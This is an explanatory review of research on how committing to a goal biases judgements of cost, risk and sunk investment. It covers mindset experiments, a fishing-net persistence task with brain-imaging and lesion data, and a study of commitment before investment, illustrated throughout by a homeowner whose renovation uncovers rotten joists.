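# How an engaged goal biases judgements of cost, evidence and past investment, and what reduces the bias

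## What it means for a goal to be engaged

People who have settled on a goal tend to judge it differently from people still deciding whether to adopt it. Motivation psychologists have studied this difference since the 1980s. Behavioural economists have studied a closely related tendency, which is to put more money into a failing project because so much has already been spent on it.

A goal is engaged when a person has adopted it and is carrying it out, rather than only considering it. Suppose a homeowner is halfway through a renovation and has spent 60,000 euros when the builder finds rot in the floor joists. To decide whether to go on, the owner has to judge what the rest of the work will cost, how likely it is to produce the house they wanted, what the rot implies for the rest of the building, and whether the 60,000 euros should matter at all. Future cost and the chance of success were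 already open questions before the work began, when the owner was only considering the renovation and the goal was not yet engaged.

### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

*The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, a 2025 review by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, defines a goal as a mental representation of a desired future outcome that guides behaviour over time. It distinguishes the goal from the actions that serve it and from its utility, meaning how much good it would do the person. For someone building a house, the finished house is the goal, plastering is an action, and what the house would be worth to them is its utility. The distinction matters because each part can change without the others. The owner can sack the plasterer and still want the finished house, and can keep that goal even after its utility falls.

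The definition assumes that the word "goal" refers to something in the person's head. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, warns against taking this for granted, since observers readily read purposes into behaviour, even into the movements of geometric shapes in a film. But Hommel does conclude that people represent the expected results of their actions before they act, so a more limited version of the concept still holds.

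In the 1940s, the psychologist Kurt Lewin argued that choosing a goal and pursuing it are separate problems. He explained the choice with a formula that multiplies how much a person values an outcome by how likely they think it is. Later researchers hoped the formula would also explain how hard people work once they have chosen, and Gollwitzer (1990), in *Action Phases and Mind-Sets*, recounts why it did not. An obstacle lowers the expected chance of success, so by the formula it should lower effort, yet people commonly try harder when they hit one. For example, an owner who finds rot partway through a renovation might start working weekends.

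A person can want something badly without having an engaged goal. Gollwitzer and Bargh (2023), in *Two Routes to the Self-Regulation of Motivation and Goals*, give the example of someone who longs to become an artist and thinks it feasible, but does nothing about it because other goals take up their time.

### The action phases and the Rubicon

The standard account of how a wish becomes an engaged goal is the Rubicon model of action phases, which the psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer developed in the 1980s. It divides the course of an action into four phases. The person first deliberates about whether a goal is desirable and feasible. After deciding to pursue it, they plan when, where and how to act. They then act, and finally they evaluate the result against what they set out to get.

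People usually stop deliberating before they have answered every question. According to Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018), in *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action*, they stop once they reach a certain level of clarity, which is higher for important decisions and lower when information is hard to get. People can also reach a decision sooner by thinking in detail about how they would carry out one of the options, as participants in one experiment did. A homeowner who begins choosing tiles before deciding whether to renovate may be doing the same thing.

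Heckhausen and Gollwitzer (1987), in *Thought contents and cognitive functioning in motivational versus volitional states of mind*, compared the decision to pursue a goal to Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, the river at Italy's boundary, which committed him to civil war. Gollwitzer meant that deciding ends the constant weighing of pros and cons, though the image suggests a point of no return and many readers have taken it that way. The commitment that follows is a felt obligation to the goal, and its initial strength depends on how desirable and feasible the goal looked beforehand. Other researchers, including some who study why people keep investing in failing projects, use "commitment" for the binding effect of a person's past actions. The renovating owner has both kinds of commitment, which is one reason it is hard to say what keeps the work going.

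The phases can overlap, and much action resumes something begun earlier without fresh deliberation. Hommel's more serious objection is that the four phases follow how action feels to the person acting, with little evidence that this experience drives the underlying processes. Holton and colleagues argue that if people stop weighing alternatives once they set a goal, it is hard to explain how they ever give one up. They suggest that people keep checking the current goal against some threshold, such as an expected rate of progress, without constantly reviewing the alternatives.

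According to *Changing behavior using the model of action phases* (Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2020), the mindset theory of action phases superseded the Rubicon model, keeping its four phases and attaching a mindset to each. This use of "mindset" comes from experiments that Oskar Külpe reported in 1904 and is unrelated to the popular idea of a "growth mindset". Külpe told participants which feature to attend to, such as the position of the colours, then showed them four coloured nonsense syllables for an eighth of a second. They reported that feature very accurately and did very badly on the others. Külpe's school concluded that taking on a task prepares the mind for it at the expense of other things.

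Gollwitzer applied this reasoning to the phases by asking what each one requires. Someone deciding which wish to adopt as a goal needs to know what is desirable and feasible, and would choose badly if they ignored the drawbacks. Their state of mind, the deliberative mindset, should therefore make them open-minded and even-handed in reading the evidence. Someone planning when, where and how to pursue a goal they have already chosen needs to get started, and doubts about the goal only get in the way. Their state of mind, the implemental mindset, should therefore make them attentive to practical detail, favourable towards the goal and optimistic about success. Experiments have supported many of these predictions, though with complications.

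The owner with the rotten joists has finished planning and is well into the work. Gollwitzer predicted that people in this phase would resist information that might reopen the question even more strongly than people who are still planning. But Gollwitzer and Keller (2016), in *Mindset Theory*, acknowledge that researchers have mostly studied the first two phases and done little on the others. Much of the laboratory evidence on mindsets therefore concerns people who, unlike the owner, have a plan but have not started to act on it.

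### How experimenters engage a goal

The most common way to engage a goal in an experiment is to have people plan. Gollwitzer describes the procedure in *The Goal Concept*, a lecture published in 2018. Participants in the implemental condition name a project they have decided on but not yet begun, list the steps it needs, and write down when, where and how they will take each one. Participants in the deliberative condition name an important personal problem that they keep thinking about but have not resolved. They list the good and bad consequences, short-term and long-term, of acting and of leaving things as they are, and estimate how probable each one is. Everyone then does a second task that appears unrelated to the first. Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Steller (1990), for instance, asked participants to produce ideas spontaneously and looked at whether those ideas leaned towards weighing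 options or towards taking action.

The method's main strength is that the second task is unrelated to the goal. If planning a house move makes someone more confident about general-knowledge questions, facts about the move cannot be the reason. Researchers lose this advantage when they ask about the goal itself. People adopt goals they already think desirable and feasible, so a planner's optimism about a project may be what led them to choose it. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because researchers instruct one group to choose a settled project and the other an unsettled one. Mood may also differ between the groups, since dwelling on a persistent worry feels different from laying out the steps of a project one likes. Unless researchers measure mood, they cannot separate its effect from that of the mindset.

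A second method creates the goal in the laboratory. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024), participants filled fishing nets on a screen. (The vmPFC, or ventromedial prefrontal cortex, is a region at the front of the brain.) On each trial they saw how much octopus, crab and fish was on offer and took one of them. A net could hold only one kind, so switching meant throwing away the catch so far, and only a full net earned a reward. The offers drifted from trial to trial and sometimes jumped, which could make it sensible to abandon a half-full net. Participants bring no earlier beliefs about the goal into the experiment. But the design cannot easily separate progress from investment, since a fuller net is both closer to completion and a bigger loss if thrown away. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) also found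 that people favour goals on which they have made progress, and it has the same difficulty.

An experiment can avoid this problem by leaving out investment. Holton and colleagues' review describes one in which adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later, and learned what each would cost either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs after choosing tended to stay with their choice, although they had put nothing into it yet, so the choice alone was enough to produce some commitment.

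Experimenters can also engage a goal with cues, without asking for any decision. Gollwitzer and Bargh report a driving task in which priming the goal of being fast (bringing it to mind indirectly) made participants drive faster and make more mistakes, even when their explicit goal was to drive carefully. The goal was engaged without any planning or spending. This method is the least like the house example, because a cue may change a person's mood or alertness as well as their goals, and because participants have not committed to anything. Priming studies also have a mixed replication record, so this evidence deserves less weight.

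### Bias compared with what?

A biased judgement departs from some standard, and researchers on engaged goals use several. The simplest is what actually happens. If the owner says the work will take four months and it takes nine, the forecast was wrong. One wrong forecast may be bad luck, so a claim of bias needs errors that tend in the same direction across many people.

Another standard is a comparison group, which can show that engagement shifts judgement without showing which group is nearer the truth. In a general-knowledge test that Gollwitzer and Keller describe, participants who had been planning were more confident in their answers than participants who had been deliberating. Among men, the planners were overconfident and the deliberators were realistic. Among women, the planners were realistic and the deliberators underrated themselves.

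In the fishing task, Holton and colleagues compared people with a model that approximates the best possible play. It simulates many runs of future offers, using the same random process that generates the real ones, and picks the catch that would fill a net soonest on average. For each participant, the researchers measured how much better switching had to be, as estimated by the model, before the participant was as likely to switch as to stay. A value of zero means no bias, and a value above zero means persistence bias, which is staying with the current goal more often than the expected rewards justify. The model doesn't account for the effort of thinking or of changing course, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable response to that effort.

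For past spending the usual standard is a rule: only future costs and benefits count. Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish (2021), in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, give the reason, which is that every possible future contains the same past. Write *S* for the money already spent, *C* for the cost still to come, *p* for the chance of success and *V* for what success would add to the value of the house as it stands. If a failed attempt adds nothing, the two options come to:

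- going on: *pV* − *C* − *S*
- stopping: −*S*

*S*, the 60,000 euros already spent, appears in both and cancels, so going on is better whenever *pV* is greater than *C*. Suppose the finished house would be worth 100,000 euros more to the owner than the half-finished one. Before the rot, with an 80% chance of success and 50,000 euros left to pay, going on was worth 30,000 euros on average. After it, with a 60% chance and 70,000 euros to pay, going on would lose 10,000 on average.

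Past work can still matter under the rule. The owner has paid for wiring and a new roof, and these lower *C*. An owner who is nearly done therefore has a good reason to continue that a neighbour with the same budget and bare walls does not have. The mistake is to count the spending a second time, as a reason in its own right.

### Correcting a judgement and letting go of a goal

If somebody tries to help the owner judge better, one possible result is correction, in which the judgement moves closer to the standard while the goal stays engaged. For example, the owner gets an independent quote, sees that the remaining cost is 70,000 euros and not 50,000, and still wants the house. The other possible result is goal disengagement, in which the owner withdraws both effort and commitment.

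*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025), which covers 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they run into difficulty, distinguishes the cognitive side of disengagement from the behavioural side. One can happen without the other. For example, a homeowner may send the builders home but still long for the new kitchen, or keep paying them long after losing interest in it. Theorists in this field expect both states to harm well-being. People can also disengage partially by replacing the original goal with a smaller version of it, such as finishing the ground floor but not the attic.

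Whether people give up a goal and whether they judge it accurately are separate questions. Gollwitzer's 2018 lecture describes what Veronika Brandstätter and Julia Schüler call an action crisis, in which someone whose pursuit is going badly starts deliberating again about whether to continue. That person may quit with an accurate view of the costs, or may quit from exhaustion while still misjudging them. Someone else may correct every figure and carry on because the corrected figures still favour finishing the house. A study that counts only how many people quit therefore cannot show whether they judged any better. It also has to measure their judgements against one of the standards above. If finishing is still worth the money, a remedy that makes more owners quit leaves them worse off.

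## How planning a goal changes the weighing of pros, cons and chances

Most experiments testing Gollwitzer's predictions about the two mindsets use the written exercise described earlier. One group weighs an unresolved decision, another plans a project it has already decided to pursue, and both then do an unrelated task.

### The exercise

Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, set out the instructions for deliberators, which follow those of Gollwitzer and Kinney (1989). Deliberators must choose a complex problem, and not one they will probably never decide. American students chose questions such as whether to go to graduate school or end a relationship. Deliberators list the consequences and the difficulties they would expect in carrying out the change.

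Planners choose a complex project that they could finish within three months, such as finding a good job or losing weight, and plan its five most important steps. Both groups first look at a completed example about going on holiday, which they believe an earlier participant wrote. The exercise takes 30 to 40 minutes.

*Mindset Dynamics in Risk Taking* (Rahn, 2016) points out that the deliberative version has a weakness, because people who spend half an hour weighing a decision may end up making it and so stop deliberating. Researchers therefore check whether this has happened. In one experiment, 24 of 26 deliberators said afterwards that they had not yet decided, while 25 of 26 planners said that they had. The planners also felt much more determined (8.2 against 4.6 on a nine-point scale).

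The two groups also write about different things, and unresolved problems might be harder or less attractive than settled projects. Taylor and Gollwitzer had two coders rate 20 problems and 20 projects without knowing which group had produced them. The coders saw no difference in complexity, desirability or feasibility, although a sample this small could only have revealed a large difference.

### Control over a light

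Gollwitzer and Kinney asked participants to try to turn on a light by either pressing a button or not pressing it, and then to estimate how much control they had. In fact they had none. According to Keller and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Mindsets Affect Risk Perception and Risk-Taking Behavior*, the light came on 75% of the time in the frequent condition and 25% of the time in the infrequent one, whether or not the participant pressed. A natural measure of control is how much pressing changes the chance of the light coming on:

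control = P(light if pressed) − P(light if not pressed)

This is 0.75 − 0.75 in the frequent condition and 0.25 − 0.25 in the infrequent one, so the right answer is zero in both.

When the light came on often, planners believed they were controlling it, and deliberators did not. When it came on rarely, the planners' belief was much weaker. Planning therefore made people more likely to credit themselves with successes due to chance, but did not make them feel powerful whatever happened. A control group that had done neither exercise showed a clearly stronger illusion of control than the deliberators and a somewhat weaker one than the planners.

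Gollwitzer and Kinney suggested that planners stop asking whether they can control the light and set out to control it. In support of this, the more determined participants were to carry out their projects, the more control they thought they had. The more intensively deliberators had thought about their problems, the weaker their illusion of control was. These correlations do not show that determination causes the illusion. But the task, unlike those in most mindset experiments, has a correct answer, and the deliberators came closer to it.

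### Which thoughts come to mind

If the two mindsets prepare people for different problems, people should also think differently about matters unrelated to their own goals. Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Steller (1990), in *Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets*, tested this with fairy tales. After the exercise, male students in Bochum read the openings of three tales and wrote the next three sentences of each. A control group had looked at photographs of nature for half an hour instead of doing the exercise. In one tale, a widowed king has to go to war and knows nobody he can trust to look after his daughter. Two raters, who did not know which group had written which story, counted how often the main character weighed up what to do or asked for advice, and how often he planned or acted.

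Deliberators wrote the most about weighing options, planners wrote the most about acting, and the control group fell in between on both. The paper reports 97 participants, but the analysis covers 87. The effects were modest, and weighing was rare in every group because fairy tales usually require the hero to act.

In a memory experiment, the same researchers created the mindsets without the written exercise. Male students in Munich had either not yet chosen between two sets of collage materials, or had just chosen and were waiting to start. They then read the thoughts of eight people facing decisions. One was an elderly woman wondering whether to invite her grandchildren for the summer. She considered pros and cons (they might help in the garden, or break the good china) and practical steps (if she decided to invite them, she would write to her daughter first and then telephone). Students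 who had chosen remembered more of the practical thoughts than undecided students did. Undecided students remembered slightly more of the pros and cons, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Judging by the statistics, the researchers analysed 51 of the 69 people they recruited.

To study how people think about their own goals, Taylor and Gollwitzer asked 80 male students in Munich to reflect freely, for as long as they liked, and then report their thoughts. Twenty-six considered an unresolved question, 25 considered whether they had been right to choose a project they had not yet begun, and 29 did the same for a project already under way. The undecided students reported an average of 1.65 pros and 1.85 cons. Those who had decided but not started reported 1.20 pros and 0.24 cons, a ratio of five to one. Those who had started reported 0.62 pros and 0.14 cons, a similar ratio,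 and had the most off-topic thoughts.

The last group is the closest match to a homeowner in the middle of a renovation, and this research includes few such people. But the ratios are based on very few thoughts. The 29 men with a project under way came up with about 18 pros and 4 cons in total.

Selection may also explain much of the result, since people adopt goals that already look good to them, while a question often stays unresolved because its pros and cons are close to balanced. The students might have reported the same ratios even if their mindsets had no effect on their thinking. Only about 6% of all the thoughts concerned the chances of success, and the groups did not differ on this.

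### Self-ratings and perceived risk

Taylor and Gollwitzer also used the written exercise in two experiments that asked about matters other than the goal. In one, 81 students did the exercise, then estimated how likely they and the average student of their gender were to suffer five misfortunes, including a car accident, divorce and depression. Planners rated their own risk further below the average student's than deliberators did. Deliberators had lower self-esteem than planners, but the groups did not differ reliably on a questionnaire about general optimism.

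In the other experiment, 70 students did the exercise, rated themselves against the average student on 21 qualities such as cheerfulness and academic ability, and estimated eight risks. Planners rated themselves highest and deliberators lowest. Planners also felt safer, especially from risks that people see as controllable, such as divorce or a drinking problem.

Taylor and Gollwitzer describe the deliberators as relatively realistic, and in one respect they were. If the students were typical, they should on average have rated themselves as average. All the groups rated themselves above average, but the deliberators did so least. However, discouragement can also bring a group's ratings closer to average. Deliberating women rated themselves lower than any other group did, while deliberating men rated themselves about the same as men in the control group. Deliberating women also underrated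 themselves in the general-knowledge test mentioned earlier. Deliberation may therefore lower confidence generally, which would make overconfident people more accurate and underconfident people less so.

The control groups in these two experiments were a weak point because they filled in the questionnaires together in a classroom in about ten minutes, whereas everyone else worked alone for most of an hour. Keller and Gollwitzer corrected this in a close replication with 114 German school pupils, in which the control group searched a Czech text for the letter "m". Planners again felt safer than deliberators from controllable risks, which this time were committing a felony, contracting HIV, becoming obese and developing a drinking problem. The gap was 2.1 points, compared with 4.9 in the original experiment. There was no difference for uncontrollable risks, such as a terrorist attack or the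 flu. With all eight risks combined, the three groups differed significantly only after the researchers adjusted for negative mood.

Keller and Gollwitzer then tested whether people also act on this optimism. In their second experiment, 75 students inflated 20 balloons on a computer. Each pump added five cents to a balloon's value, and a balloon that burst was worth nothing. Participants could stop at any point and bank the money. Deliberators stopped sooner than planners and burst fewer balloons.

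The deliberators were not better judges of the game, though. Balloons burst after 59 pumps on average, and aiming for about that number would have earned the most on average. All the groups stopped well short of it, the deliberators furthest of all. People usually play this game too timidly, so extra caution didn't help the deliberators as it would have in a game that people usually play too boldly.

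### Openness to incidental information

Gollwitzer also expected deliberators to be more open to information in general, because any of it might be relevant to a choice they had yet to make. Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Mindsets and pre-conscious open-mindedness to incidental information*, tested this on students at New York University. Participants counted certain letters in strings of d's and p's, and an irrelevant word flashed up for 0.3 seconds before half of the strings. They then took an unannounced memory test on the words.

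In the first experiment, with 46 students, deliberators recognised the words faster than planners but no more accurately. In the second, with 38, deliberators were more accurate but no faster. In the third, with 54, the groups again differed only in accuracy. Fujita and colleagues suggest that the different ways of creating the mindsets made people focus on speed in one case and on accuracy in the other, but they proposed this after seeing the results. Counting a difference in either speed or accuracy as support gives two chances of finding one by luck. When Fujita and colleagues combined all three experiments, the difference in accuracy was clear and the difference in speed was borderline.

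### Does planning inflate or does deliberating deflate?

If planners are more optimistic than deliberators, planning could have raised optimism or deliberating could have lowered it. A control group can help show which. The table gives the group averages.

| Experiment | Measure | Deliberating | Control | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gollwitzer and colleagues | Weighing in fairy tales (episodes) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
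| Gollwitzer and colleagues | Acting in fairy tales (episodes) | 5.81 | 6.94 | 7.85 |
| Gollwitzer and colleagues | Practical thoughts recalled | 4.88 | 6.63 | 8.17 |
| Taylor and Gollwitzer | Self-ratings (84 = average student) | 95.9 | 102.9 | 111.9 |
| Taylor and Gollwitzer | Feeling safer than others, controllable risks | 3.4 | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| Keller and Gollwitzer | Feeling safer than others, controllable risks | 5.6 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
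| Keller and Gollwitzer | Pumps per unburst balloon | 37.8 | 45.6 | 46.3 |
| Fujita and colleagues | Recognition accuracy (0.5 = guessing) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Whether planning or deliberating accounts for the difference between the two groups depends on the measure. On perceived risk, the control group resembles the deliberators, so planning seems to make people more optimistic than usual. On the balloon task and memory for irrelevant words, the control group resembles the planners, so deliberating seems to make people more cautious and more open than usual. On self-ratings and thoughts, the control group falls roughly in the middle.

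It also depends on what the control group was doing. Control groups have looked at photographs, hunted for letters, written down whatever came to mind, or done nothing beforehand. None of these is certain to leave people in a neutral state. Rahn cites researchers who think people deliberate by default when they face an unfamiliar task. If so, a control group given such a task would also be deliberating to some extent.

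### Why the unrelated task matters

Gollwitzer and colleagues argue that a mental procedure practised in one task carries over to the next if it is useful there. People who have been weighing pros and cons have practised setting one against the other, and people who have been planning have practised putting steps in order. The researchers would not expect either kind of practice to affect arithmetic, for example. They also note that the effects they found lasted 15 to 30 minutes, whereas bringing a single concept to mind, such as kindness, usually affects judgement for no more than a few minutes.

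Carry-over is also evidence against the idea that planners are optimistic only because they picked promising projects. But it does not show how much planning distorts a person's view of the project they are planning, which the homeowner with the rotten joists would want to know.

Mood remains an alternative explanation. In both of Taylor and Gollwitzer's experiments with the exercise, deliberators felt much worse than planners. When the researchers adjusted for mood statistically, the differences in perceived risk remained, but in the first experiment the difference in self-esteem shrank and was no longer significant. Such an adjustment removes only the part of mood's effect that a short questionnaire can measure. Stronger evidence against this explanation comes from experiments that found mindset effects even though the groups' moods did not differ, namely Keller and Gollwitzer's and the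 last two by Fujita and colleagues. However, Keller and Gollwitzer measured mood after the risk questions, so an earlier difference could have faded by then.

Participants might also carry over habits from the written exercise, which is partly Gollwitzer's own explanation. But if writing out drawbacks for half an hour makes anyone more cautious, the writing could be the cause, and whether the person has made a decision might not matter. Some experiments avoid this problem by leaving out the exercise. In the collage experiment and the first experiment by Fujita and colleagues, the groups differed only in whether they had already made a choice, and the results still went in the predicted direction. Gollwitzer and Kinney also ran a version of the light experiment in which some participants tried out two devices before choosing between them. Rahn objects that these people may have thought the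 real test had not started, and so made less effort. Fujita and colleagues asked participants how committed they were to doing well and found no reliable difference between the groups.

Finally, participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and go along with it. Gollwitzer and colleagues presented the exercise and the fairy tales as two separate studies, using different typefaces and paper, and no participant said afterwards that the two seemed connected. Keller and Gollwitzer took similar precautions. Guessing is least likely to explain the results for the flashed words, because remembering is hard to fake and participants did not expect a memory test. Fujita and colleagues excluded anyone who said they had expected one. But memory for irrelevant words has no direct bearing on pros, cons or chances. Questions about one's own risks and qualities do, but participants could more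 easily give the answers that seem to be wanted.

### How well the findings hold up

Gollwitzer is an author of every experiment in the table, and most of the groups had 16 to 43 people. Groups that small can easily produce exaggerated effects. Rahn mentions the Reproducibility Project, in which researchers repeated 100 psychology studies published in 2008 and obtained similarly strong statistical results in only 36% of them. The project sampled three journals, one of which had published the experiments on the light, the fairy tales and perceived risk in earlier years. The smaller gap in Keller and Gollwitzer's replication fits this pattern of weaker results when studies are repeated.

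Weinstein and Lyon (1999) found the opposite of Taylor and Gollwitzer's result. They studied householders who were considering whether to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas. Those who had decided to test thought themselves more at risk than those who were undecided. Keller and Gollwitzer reply that these people had not done a planning exercise, and that the researchers asked about the very risk the decision concerned. This is a fair objection, since people who feel at risk are more likely to decide to test, so the radon study is not really a failed replication. It does show that someone who has settled on a goal can be more worried than someone who has not, when the goal is to protect themselves.

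Studies of gambling have had mixed results. Keller and Gollwitzer report that Hügelschäfer and Achtziger (2014) gave people hypothetical financial gambles and found that planning made women take more risks than deliberating did, but made men take fewer. Rahn tracked participants' eyes as they chose between lotteries in 40 trials. Planners examined the information more intensively than deliberators did, but the two groups and a control group made the same choices.

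The lotteries stated their odds, so participants could calculate what each option was worth, but nobody told the balloon players how likely a balloon was to burst. Keller and Gollwitzer acknowledge that their results might have been different in a game with known probabilities. If planning mainly affects judgement when the odds are unknown, that would explain both results, though the two experiments also differ in other ways. It would also mean that planning could bias the homeowner's judgement, because nobody can tell them the exact odds of finding more rot.

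## How a chosen goal narrows attention and resists better options

Unlike most of the mindset experiments, Holton and colleagues' fishing-net task tests people who are partway through pursuing a goal. The researchers set the rules for how the offers changed, so they could calculate how good each decision to continue or switch was.

### The fishing task

Participants fill a net with octopus, crab or fish, and lose what they have caught so far if they switch to another kind. A full net earns 25 pence. Each session has a set number of turns, so participants earn most by filling each net quickly.

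The nets held between 12 and 72 units. Offers started at around 6, and when one jumped, it landed 3 to 9 units above or below its starting level.

Thirty people in Oxford played 300 turns inside a brain scanner and 100 outside it. They filled 52 nets on average, according to *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit* (Holton, 2024), the doctoral thesis in which the study began. They switched on 13% of turns, excluding the first turn of each net. More than half of those switches came on the second or third turn of a net, when there was little in it to lose.

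### When switching pays

Suppose for simplicity that offers never change. A net of 100 already holds 60 octopus, octopus is on offer at 4 a turn, and crab at *b* a turn. Filling the net takes:

- staying with octopus: (100 − 60) / 4 = 10 turns
- switching to crab: 100 / *b* turns

Switching is quicker once *b* is above 10, so crab has to be more than two and a half times as plentiful as octopus. Someone who stays with octopus when crab is at 9 is making the right choice. The threshold rises as the net fills, and with 80 octopus in the net, crab would have to be above 20. Most of people's reluctance to abandon a nearly full net is therefore sensible, and only the excess should be measured as bias.

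Real offers change, so the benchmark has to simulate future offers. The simulation, called a tree-search model, generates 10,000 possible futures for each good. The value of switching is the average number of turns it would save.

The model falls short of perfect play because it assumes that a player who picks a good will stay with it until the net is full. Holton also built a version that allowed later switches, but the two behaved too similarly to tell apart. The researchers compared the tree search with simpler rules, such as always taking the biggest bar, or assuming that offers stay constant, as in the example above. The tree search best explained the choices of 27 of the 30 participants.

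It still underestimated how long they would stay. To measure this, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's choices. If *x* is the number of turns that switching would save, the curve can be written as:

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *d*)))

Here *k* describes how closely the person's choices follow *x*. Someone who chooses almost at random has a *k* near zero and a nearly flat curve. The persistence bias, *d*, is the value of *x* at which the person is indifferent. A larger *d* shifts the whole curve towards staying.

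In the worked example, switching saves 10 − 100/*b* turns, so a person with bias *d* is indifferent between switching and staying when *b* = 100 / (10 − *d*).

| Persistence bias (turns) | Crab offer at which the person is indifferent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 20 |

A bias of five turns doubles the offer needed. Someone with a bias of ten turns would be more likely to stay than switch, however much crab was offered.

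All 30 participants had a bias above zero. The measure was fairly stable between the two sessions, with a reliability of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement), but with so few people the true figure could be as low as 0.25. The bias also grew as the net filled, beyond the rise in threshold already included in the model. People with a larger bias took longer to fill a net (a correlation of 0.61), but this is nearly true by definition, since the bias measures departure from near-optimal play.

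### Temptation and frustration

People can give up a goal because it gets worse, which Holton and colleagues call frustration, or because an alternative gets better, which they call temptation. For the homeowner, rot in the joists is frustration, and a finished house coming up for sale on the same street is temptation.

In the worked example, staying and switching are equally good when crab is at 10. If crab then jumps to 20, switching saves five turns. If octopus instead drops to about 2.7, staying takes 15 turns and switching also saves five. The tree-search model treats the two cases alike, as would a person who simply gave the current goal a fixed bonus.

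As the net filled, changes in the current offer and temptation from alternatives both influenced participants' choices less than the model would predict, but the influence of temptation faded faster. Outside the scanner, a good alternative at first made people hesitate. Later in the net it stopped doing so, while changes in the current offer still affected how quickly they responded. Holton ran the same analysis on simulated players that used the tree search and did not find this pattern in their choices, so the rules of the game alone do not produce it.

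Holton and colleagues' explanation is selective attention, in which people pursuing a goal take in less about everything else. They tested this with a second task, which participants did before each of the 100 turns outside the scanner. Pictures of the octopus, crab and fish flashed for half a second in random places, and participants then clicked where they thought each had been. They knew their answers would not affect the offers.

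Participants placed the creature they were currently collecting faster and more accurately than the other two. Their accuracy for that creature improved the longer they had been collecting it, while their accuracy for the others stayed the same. People with a bigger gap in accuracy between the current creature and the others also had a bigger persistence bias (correlation 0.50). The researchers measured the bias inside the scanner and attention outside it, so the link does not come from one unusual session.

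The correlation is based on 30 people, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73. It also doesn't show whether attending to octopus makes a person keep choosing it, or valuing octopus more makes them attend to it. Holton thinks both may happen, and points to other experiments in which steering people's attention towards an item made them more likely to choose it. The fishing task didn't steer attention, so a more direct test would be to make the alternatives more conspicuous late in filling the net and check whether the bias shrank.

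### Brain scans and brain damage

The scans measured changes in blood oxygen, which rises and falls with local brain activity. Activity in the vmPFC increased as the net filled, even between choices. People with a stronger signal tended to have a larger persistence bias (a correlation of 0.46) and a larger attention gap (0.48). These correlations come from the same 30 people and are as imprecise as the one between attention and persistence.

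Like temptation and frustration, the response of the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, to the value of the best alternative faded as the net filled. Its response to the current goal did not fade. The anterior cingulate cortex was more active when switching was worth more, and this response did not fade significantly, so some information about the alternatives apparently still reached the brain when the net was nearly full. If so, people did not miss the other bars entirely, but they may have given them less weight.

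Scans can show that activity in a brain region accompanies persistence, but not that the activity causes it. To get better evidence of causation, Holton and colleagues gave the task to patients with brain damage and to 27 people of similar age without it. They recruited 26 patients, but one failed the comprehension questions and two could not finish, leaving 23. The task was played online and lasted 250 turns.

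The researchers tested each point in the brain to see whether patients with damage there had a smaller persistence bias. Only one area, in the vmPFC, passed their test. Five patients had damage in it, and four of them also had damage at the exact spot where the scans had shown the progress signal. Those four had an average indifference point 3.8 turns lower than the other patients and 3.0 turns lower than the comparison group. In the worked example, taking three turns off a bias of five would lower the crab offer needed from 20 to 12.5.

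The five patients' lower persistence doesn't seem to reflect more random play, because their choices followed the value of switching as closely as other people's did. They also filled nets faster than the other patients with brain damage, by 0.76 of a turn per net. They were only 0.32 of a turn faster than people without brain damage, which could easily be chance, so the improvement is clear only in comparison with the other patients.

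With only four or five patients, one unusual person could change the result. The area only just passed the test, at 269 points against the 255 needed to rule out chance. Brain damage rarely stays within one region, and nobody had measured these patients' persistence before they were injured. Everyone also saw the same sequence of offers, so the advantage may depend partly on that sequence. The scans and the patient results do point to the same area, which is some reassurance.

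The part of the brain that helps people ignore alternatives to their goal may also help them notice information they need for planning, so people wouldn't necessarily be better off without it. Holton's thesis includes a second study, in which patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, the larger region that contains the vmPFC, played a board game similar to noughts and crosses but more complicated. They planned worse than other people because they overlooked relevant information.

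### Commitment before any investment

Players in the fishing task always had something in the net when they chose to stay, so the study cannot show whether choosing a goal is enough to create a bias. *Because I want to* (Chu and Schulz, 2022) tested this in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people could switch goals before putting anything into either.

Adults read four stories and chose which of two characters to help in each, such as hungry kittens or lost ones. To help, they had to do a dull task, and one character's task was always longer, for example 20 clicks instead of 5. One group saw the tasks before choosing. The other group chose first, then learned that their character's task was the longer one, and could switch. Among the 56 adults, those who saw the tasks first chose the longer one 1.14 times out of four on average, while those who chose first stuck with it 2.89 times.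 The figures were almost the same (1.14 and 2.81) for 42 children aged four to six, who copied simple or complicated drawings instead of clicking.

Chu and Schulz argue that none of the usual explanations fits, because participants had not invested anything, could easily compare the two tasks, and would not look bad for switching. They suggest that a goal is rewarding as soon as a person adopts it, because the person then knows what to do and think about next. On this account, people do not reconsider a goal unless something makes it less valuable.

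Individual preferences may be a simpler explanation for the result. Chu and Schulz designed the characters to be equally appealing, and people on the whole may well have found them so, but an individual can still prefer lost kittens to hungry ones. The longer task always went with the preferred character in the group that chose first, but only about half the time in the group that saw the costs first. Suppose that people liked their favourite enough to do the extra clicks 72% of the time, which is how often the first group stuck with the longer task. With no commitment effect, the second group would then choose the longer task about 36% of the time. The actual figure was 28%, so preference could account for most of the gap between the groups.

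In a follow-up with 41 adults, participants sometimes learned, just after choosing, that someone had already helped their character. They then stuck with the longer task less often, 0.85 times out of two compared with 1.41. This fits the idea that people were holding on to a valued goal, but it also fits a preference for helping the lost kittens, which would disappear once the kittens were safe. Oddly, people still stuck with the longer task about two-fifths of the time when it would help nobody. Some may have been going along with the wording of the question, which asked whether they were ready to start or wanted to switch.

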